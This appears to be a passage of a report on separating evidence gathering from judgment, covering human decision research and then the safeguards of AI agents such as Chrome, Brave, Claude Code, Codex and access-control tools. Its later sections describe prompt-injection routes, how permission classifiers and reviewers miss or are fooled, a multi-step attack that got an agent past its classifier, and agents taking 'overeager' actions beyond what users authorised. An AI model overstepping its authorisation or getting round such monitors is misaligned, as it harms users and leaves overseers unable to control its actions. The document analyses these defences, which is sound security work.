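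Later reviews support combining information mechanically. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgment. It was clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, while experts were clearly better in only a few. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found a consistent and substantial loss of accuracy when people combined the data holistically. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Decision Science News, mechanical combination improved prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even though the holistic judges included experts who knew the job and the organisation.

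The Apgar score for newborn babies is an example of this arrangement. A doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and adds up the points. The rule replaces only the weighing of the signs, so a person still has to look at the baby and judge its muscle tone.

For AI agents, this research supports having a reader that turns messy material into separate ratings. But it gives no reason to expect much from adding a language model to weigh those ratings and reach an overall view, since that is what Meehl called clinical combination. It favours using ordinary code to combine the ratings, which is consistent with the finding in *Persuaded, Not Informed* that the benefit came from code applying a policy.

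Formulas can miss unusual facts, a well-known weakness that Meehl himself illustrated. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and then the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. A typed handoff has the same weakness, because no designer can provide a field for every unusual fact that ought to settle a case. In the studies, though, experts who were free to overrule a formula tended to see such exceptions too often. A formula also needs past cases with known outcomes, or at least agreement about which factors count, so it suits a company screening thousands of applicants better than one person buying a kettle.

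### Showing the evidence in stages

What forensic examiners learn before they examine evidence can change their conclusions. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now decided that the prints didn't match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original verdict. The sample was tiny, but four of the five experts departed from their own earlier judgments of the same prints.

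Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, controls when an examiner sees each piece of evidence:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features and how clear they are.
2. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
3. The examiner may revise the first record, but only within limits, and has to document every change.

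The procedure keeps the suspect's print from influencing what the examiner sees in a smudge. An expanded version from 2021 covers other kinds of evidence. It ranks information by relevance, objectivity and potential to bias the examiner, and uses the ranking to decide what to show first. Some information, such as a suspect's confession, has no bearing on whether two prints match, so the examiner never needs to see it.

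There is good evidence of the problem that the procedure addresses. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark a print's features before and after seeing a second print to compare it with. Examiners had added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Many of those changes may have been legitimate, since a second print can show where to look. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print.

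There is less evidence that unmasking in stages makes verdicts more accurate. In a 2011 study, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case without any details of the case. The original analysts, who knew that another suspect had testified against the man being tested, had concluded that the mixture could include his DNA. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the result inconclusive. This suggests that the details mattered, but the original analysts may also have differed from the 17 in other ways, and nobody could say for certain who was right. Much of the case for unmasking in stages rests on experiments showing that context sways examiners, and relatively little on trials of the whole procedure in working laboratories.

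### Scoring the parts before the whole

In the mid-1950s, Kahneman redesigned the interview that the Israeli army used to assign recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. He had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and score each trait before moving on to the next. By his own account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. The interviewers complained about being turned into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall score, which predicted performance as well as the sum did.

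The mediating assessments protocol, which Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published in 2019, extends this to large one-off decisions such as buying a company. Before looking at the evidence, the decision makers agree on a short list of key questions, for instance about the target's technology, managers and finances. Different people answer each question from the facts and score it, without knowing the other answers. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are in. People can use intuition at that point, on the theory that it does less harm once they have seen the separate scores.

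The protocol is a sensible inference from other research, but it has had little direct testing. Its support comes mainly from the army interview and from studies of hiring, where structured interviews predict performance better than informal ones. A controlled trial would be hard to run because large acquisitions are rare and a company never learns what would have happened if it had decided differently. The two choices about gains and losses also suggest that people who score parts separately can score each one sensibly and still miss how the parts interact.

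Unlike Sawyer's formula, the protocol leaves the final weighing to judgment, so it is the closest human model for a decider that reads a handoff. A formula is better when there are many similar past cases to fit it to, while the protocol is meant for decisions without such a history.

### Advice as a recommendation or as a flag

In all of these procedures a person collects the evidence. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a biased AI system reports on a case and a person decides. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. They were instructed to call the police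 only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random.

One group had no AI advice. The other four got advice from either an unbiased model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag on calls with a risk of violence. The flag appeared in exactly the cases where the other version recommended the police. These are the results for clinicians as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference:

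| Advice | Calling the police: Black man, compared with white | Calling the police: Muslim man, compared with religion not mentioned | Calling the police when the AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without advice, clinicians showed no detectable bias. When they received biased recommendations, the odds that they would call the police were about 50% higher for Black men and for Muslim men. When they received biased flags instead, neither difference was statistically significant. Non-experts had similar results, so medical experience gave little protection against biased recommendations.

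The flags clearly had less influence than the recommendations. It is less certain that they removed the bias, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ reliably from each other. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals suggests a real difference between biased recommendations and biased flags for Muslim men, but for Black men the difference could be due to chance. Adam and colleagues also point out that the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants wary of bias.

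Clinicians still followed the flags when the model was unbiased, so they weren't ignoring flags altogether. The researchers suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped believing it. They could notice the excessive flagging because they had read the summary of each call. A decider that received only the flag would have had nothing to compare it with, so the experiment supports adding flags to the evidence more than replacing the evidence with flags.

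A flag isn't neutral either. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on AI decision support, argues that systems that only describe a situation can still favour certain goals and values. A system that flags the risk of violence draws attention to the danger the man may pose. It could just as well flag the risk that he will be harmed if the police arrive.

### People who decide from AI summaries

Shoppers now often see an AI summary above the reviews, which puts them in much the same position as a decider with a free-text handoff. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 278 people and four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a last time after seeing the other source. The summaries came in positive and negative versions that covered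 the same features. For example, "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

The summaries moved opinions in their own direction by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The fitted model implies very different effects depending on when people saw the summary and what it said:

| When people saw the summary | Move towards a negative summary | Move towards a positive summary |
|---|---|---|
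| Before the reviews | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| After the reviews | 0.62 | 0.16 |

Part of the gap between negative and positive summaries may be a ceiling effect, if the sellers' descriptions had already given people a good opinion. The effect of order is easier to interpret. A summary had about twice as much influence when people saw it first, while customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the reviews contradicted the summary, the reviews moved opinions about 0.7 points further. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

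So people can recover from a slanted summary if they go on to read the reviews. A separated decider never gets that chance.

Summaries also affect opinions on public issues, though less strongly. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Compared with no summary, a summary about benefits made attitudes more favourable (d = 0.25), and one about harms made them less favourable (d = 0.27). Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a small extra effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

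In both experiments, the researchers chose the slant. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often models add a slant without being asked. Averaged across the models, 26.42% of summaries had a different sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) from the original text. In 10.12% of cases, the summary gave extra weight to the beginning of the text.

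In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, researchers also gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. But the researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes in sentiment, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap shows the effect that badly distorted summaries can have, rather than the effect of typical ones. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. All the models were small or old by current standards, and another model judged the sentiment, so the rates of such changes may not hold for the latest models.

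The direction of the error may depend on the system. Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* reports a field study of hotel reviews in which AI summaries were more positive than the reviews they summarized. The inflation was greatest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where guests most need an accurate summary.

Structured extraction can make the problem worse. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how Amazon builds its summaries. Software finds the themes that reviewers mention most and classifies the sentiment of the reviews that mention each theme, then a language model writes a paragraph from the result. Reviews that mention none of these themes are left out. Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits at length, while real owners write about their own varied experiences, so fake reviews are more likely to be included.

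Suppose a kettle has four fake reviews that all praise its durability, and six honest ones. One honest owner complains that it broke, and the other five complain about the spout, the cord, the smell, the noise and the colour. Durability is the only common theme, and four of the five reviews that mention it are positive. The summary reports that customers like how long the kettle lasts, although most of the reviews are complaints.

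Zhai and Ching could not observe directly which reviews were fake, so they compared products more and less likely to have them. The suspect products had more positive summaries than their ratings and categories would predict. After Amazon introduced the summaries, these products rose by around 20% in the sales rankings relative to others, while products that Amazon sells itself fell by around 10%. The bias disappeared among expensive products, whose fake reviews cost more to buy. This makes other explanations less likely.

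This is close to a typed handoff, with a list of themes and a sentiment for each, and the schema gives fake reviews extra weight. Zhai and Ching argue that more accurate extraction would only increase the bias, because the software already works as designed. The shopping agent in Jacob and colleagues avoids this particular fault by scoring every review on the same fields, so that each review counts once.

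### From people to models

Researchers usually have to measure framing effects by comparing groups, because someone who has answered one version of the disease problem will remember it when reading the other. They can show that wording sways doctors in general, but they can't easily tell whether it swayed one doctor's decision about one patient. A language model has no such memory between separate runs unless the developer supplies it. A developer can therefore give the same decider the same evidence in both frames and measure the effect in the very case it is deciding:

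F = | Pr(choice c | frame 1) − Pr(choice c | frame 2) |

Here c is one of the options, such as the glass kettle. If the decider picks the glass kettle in 18 of 20 runs when the handoff gives the number of working kettles, and in 8 of 20 when it gives the number of broken ones, F is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The agent could then show the user both kettles instead of ordering one. Software can run this test automatically, but it requires more runs.

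The staged procedures are also easier to enforce with AI agents. A fingerprint examiner can't forget a detective's remark, but a developer can leave it out of a model's context window. A developer can also assign six questions to six runs that have no contact with each other, whereas six human assessors may talk. This only works if the runs are separate, because a decider that still has its first answer in context when it sees new evidence may anchor on that answer, much as a person would. Models don't get tired, so fatigue is a weaker reason to replace their judgment with a rule than it is for people. Inconsistency is still a reason, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

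The size of an effect in people does not reliably predict its size in a model. For instance, stories of hardship hardly affected the models that Chun and Elkins tested on decisions with explicit rules, while a change in layout swayed most of the model judges in *Judging the Judges*. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of each cue on the specific model being used.

Rerunning doesn't correct for omissions in the handoff, because every run starts from the same one. If the reader left out the broken lid, all of the runs will agree on the wrong kettle and F will be zero. People can partly avoid this problem. A clinician who doubted a flag could reread the call summary, and a shopper who doubts a summary can scroll down to the reviews. An isolated decider can at most ask the reader another question, which is answered by the same component that left out the lid.

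## Separation in deployed products

The best-documented commercial agents divide the work differently from most research designs. The model that chooses the actions also reads the web page or file, as in an ordinary agent. A separate model that doesn't read it then approves or rejects each action.

### Browsers that check the action without the page

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google separates evidence gathering from judgment. If a user wants a kettle, the planning model reads the listings and reviews and might propose adding a steel kettle to the cart. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about that proposal and judges whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

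Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's design, but the design lacks CaMeL's main guarantee because the planner reads the page before it chooses a step. An injected command can therefore add a step, which the critic has to catch. The critic has a fair chance of catching an email to a stranger. But if the user wants a kettle and fake reviews lead the planner to the wrong one, the proposed order still fits the user's goal, so the critic has no reason to reject it.

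Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use, and the component that sets these limits doesn't read web content either. The first release had a simplified version of these limits. The planner doesn't receive frames (embedded pages) from unrelated sites, but *What It Is, Not What It Says* points out that a third party's script can write text directly into the main page, where it passes as the site's own. On the pages tested, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. This gap exposes the planner to more hostile text, so the critic has more to catch.

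Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same metadata-only critic and human approval for steps such as payments and mass emails. Google tests Chrome's agent with automated attacks, but neither account gives a success rate.

Brave's browser agent, an opt-in feature for early testers, has a similar "alignment checker". The checker receives Brave's standing instructions, the user's request and the acting model's response, but no raw page content. Brave acknowledges that a malicious page can still attack the checker through the response. The response works like a free-text handoff and has the weakness Willison warned about. Chrome's metadata may be a narrower channel, though Parker doesn't list what it contains. Brave also runs the agent in a separate browser profile without the user's logins, which limits the damage if the checker fails.

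### A permission check without the agent's explanations

Anthropic has published much more about Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands, and users accepted 93% of these prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a language model classifier makes these decisions (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

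According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results because an attacker's text would appear there. It also removes everything the agent wrote about its own actions, because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier with an invented justification, such as a claim that the user had already implicitly approved a deletion.

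Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs on a set of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier perform worse. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. This is rare direct evidence that a decider can do better with less to read. Anthropic gives no figures, though, and it added the messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the decline.

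It does give error rates for the version it released. A fast filter checks each action, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

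The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred more permission than the user had given. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. Separation doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the classifier had the relevant evidence and weighed it badly.

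Leaving out tool results also causes errors. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, when a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. Developers can also attach notes to a tool result for the classifier to read. If a forced deletion identifies its target only through a variable set from earlier output, the classifier blocks it until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in full.

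These additions amount to a small handoff of selected facts. They seem to improve the classifier, whereas giving it the full record had made it worse. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed and missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

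Claude Code also has to guard against boundary laundering, because a subagent treats instructions from the main agent as if they came from the user. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts and the subagent's whole history when it finishes.

### A reviewer that reads the tool results

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically reads the tool outputs and Codex's visible updates as well as the user's messages, but not Codex's hidden reasoning.

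In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. They also report that human and AI testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

The 99.1% figure is measured on requests that users had approved. By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts, apparently often by reflex, so agreement with users is weak evidence that an action was safe. The two companies' miss rates also don't show which design is better, because they come from different test cases.

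Anthropic paid for a study comparing the classifier with people. The researchers gave 1,053 testers a coding task and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 prompts. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The study also didn't compare this classifier, which doesn't see tool results, with one that does.

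Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to attack, and its reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. That reviewer reads tool outputs, so a reviewer can evidently help even when it reads untrusted text.

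In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

### An attack made of ordinary steps

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code from downloaded files while auto mode was on. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one set and four of five in another. Crosley adds that each step was reasonable by itself and that the attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be true.

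The attack worked because an ordinary command did something harmful in that particular environment. Willison (2026) acknowledged in a correction to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the agent never obeyed a hidden command. The classifier wasn't shown the tool results that might have revealed the harm, but showing them might not have helped, because the agent had them and ran the code anyway.

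Separation may have done more harm afterwards. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. By design, the classifier receives neither the output that alerted Claude nor Claude's explanation, so it may have had no way to distinguish an emergency from an unexplained attempt to kill a process.

Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox with limited network access. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on software projects, limit what a compromised agent can do by giving it read-only permissions and leaving all changes to separate jobs that start after it finishes. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a check, run before those jobs, that looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the agent's output. This design separates reading from acting, but the agent that read the untrusted material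 still writes the proposed change.

### Access requests and numbered answers

Some vendors keep the model that makes the decision away from the raw material. ConductorOne (C1) sells software that controls who in a company can use which systems, and its agents approve or deny employees' requests for access. Querna's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes C1's own product. Reader agents that cannot approve requests go through the employee's stated reason and other untrusted text. They usually reduce it to a choice from a list, and sometimes to a cleaned summary. The deciding agent works from that output and the company's policy.

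The output here is a verdict, so judgment manipulation matters at least as much as hidden commands. In Querna's example, an employee writes that a request is critical and asks for immediate approval. The system drops the demand but keeps the information that someone considers the request urgent, so an employee who invents an emergency can still get "urgent" into the handoff. That could affect the verdict if the policy leaves the decider some discretion, but it shouldn't if a firm rule settles the case, such as one customers can add to bar contractors from production systems.

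Archestra, which sells a security layer for agents, uses a question-and-answer channel. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025), a vendor's account of its own product, compares the channel to the board game *Guess Who?* The decider writes multiple-choice questions about a document it can't read, and the reader replies with the number of an answer. In the published example, four questions establish that a problem report on GitHub asks for a change to the documentation, mentions specific files and isn't urgent. Those questions have 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible sets of answers, or about 5.3 bits, which is too little to carry the command hidden in the report. The answers also omit what the change is, so the decider has to ask more questions. Names and identifiers stay outside the decider's context until the system writes the final response.

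Archestra can apply the quarantine automatically when a tool result looks suspicious, or customers can choose which tools need it. With the automatic setting, an attack that doesn't look suspicious may reach the decider in full.

Microsoft includes FIDES's reader and opaque variables in its agent toolkit, but both are optional, so an agent built with the toolkit may not separate evidence gathering from judgment.

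| Product | What the deciding or checking model sees | What it never sees | Who can step in | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered web content | The user can take over | None |
| Brave | User's request, acting model's response | Raw page content | The user can allow a flagged action | None |
| Claude Code | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions, selected facts | Raw tool results, the agent's explanations | The user can approve most blocked actions | Yes |
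| Codex | User's messages, tool calls and outputs, visible updates | Hidden reasoning | The user can request one retry, which the reviewer may deny | Yes |
| C1 | Listed choices, cleaned summaries, policy | The employee's own words | Staff receive tasks the agent can't complete | None |
| Archestra | Numbered answers | Quarantined tool results | The user decides when the questions fail | None; failures described as "rare" |

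### Missing comparisons and uncounted attacks

Reports from everyday use are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Anthropic quotes a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session of 26 harmless actions is

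1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

Gusto could therefore see the same figure without facing a single dangerous action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, and may choose differently for risky work. The comparison also omits any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

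Undetected attacks are a problem for every vendor here. Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaches of its agent's defences, and Brave doubled its usual rewards, but both programmes cover only the breaches that somebody finds and reports. Manipulated judgments are especially likely to go unnoticed. If C1's agent wrongly denies an employee's request, the employee will probably complain. But an employee who gets access by inventing an emergency won't report it, and the log will show an ordinary approval.
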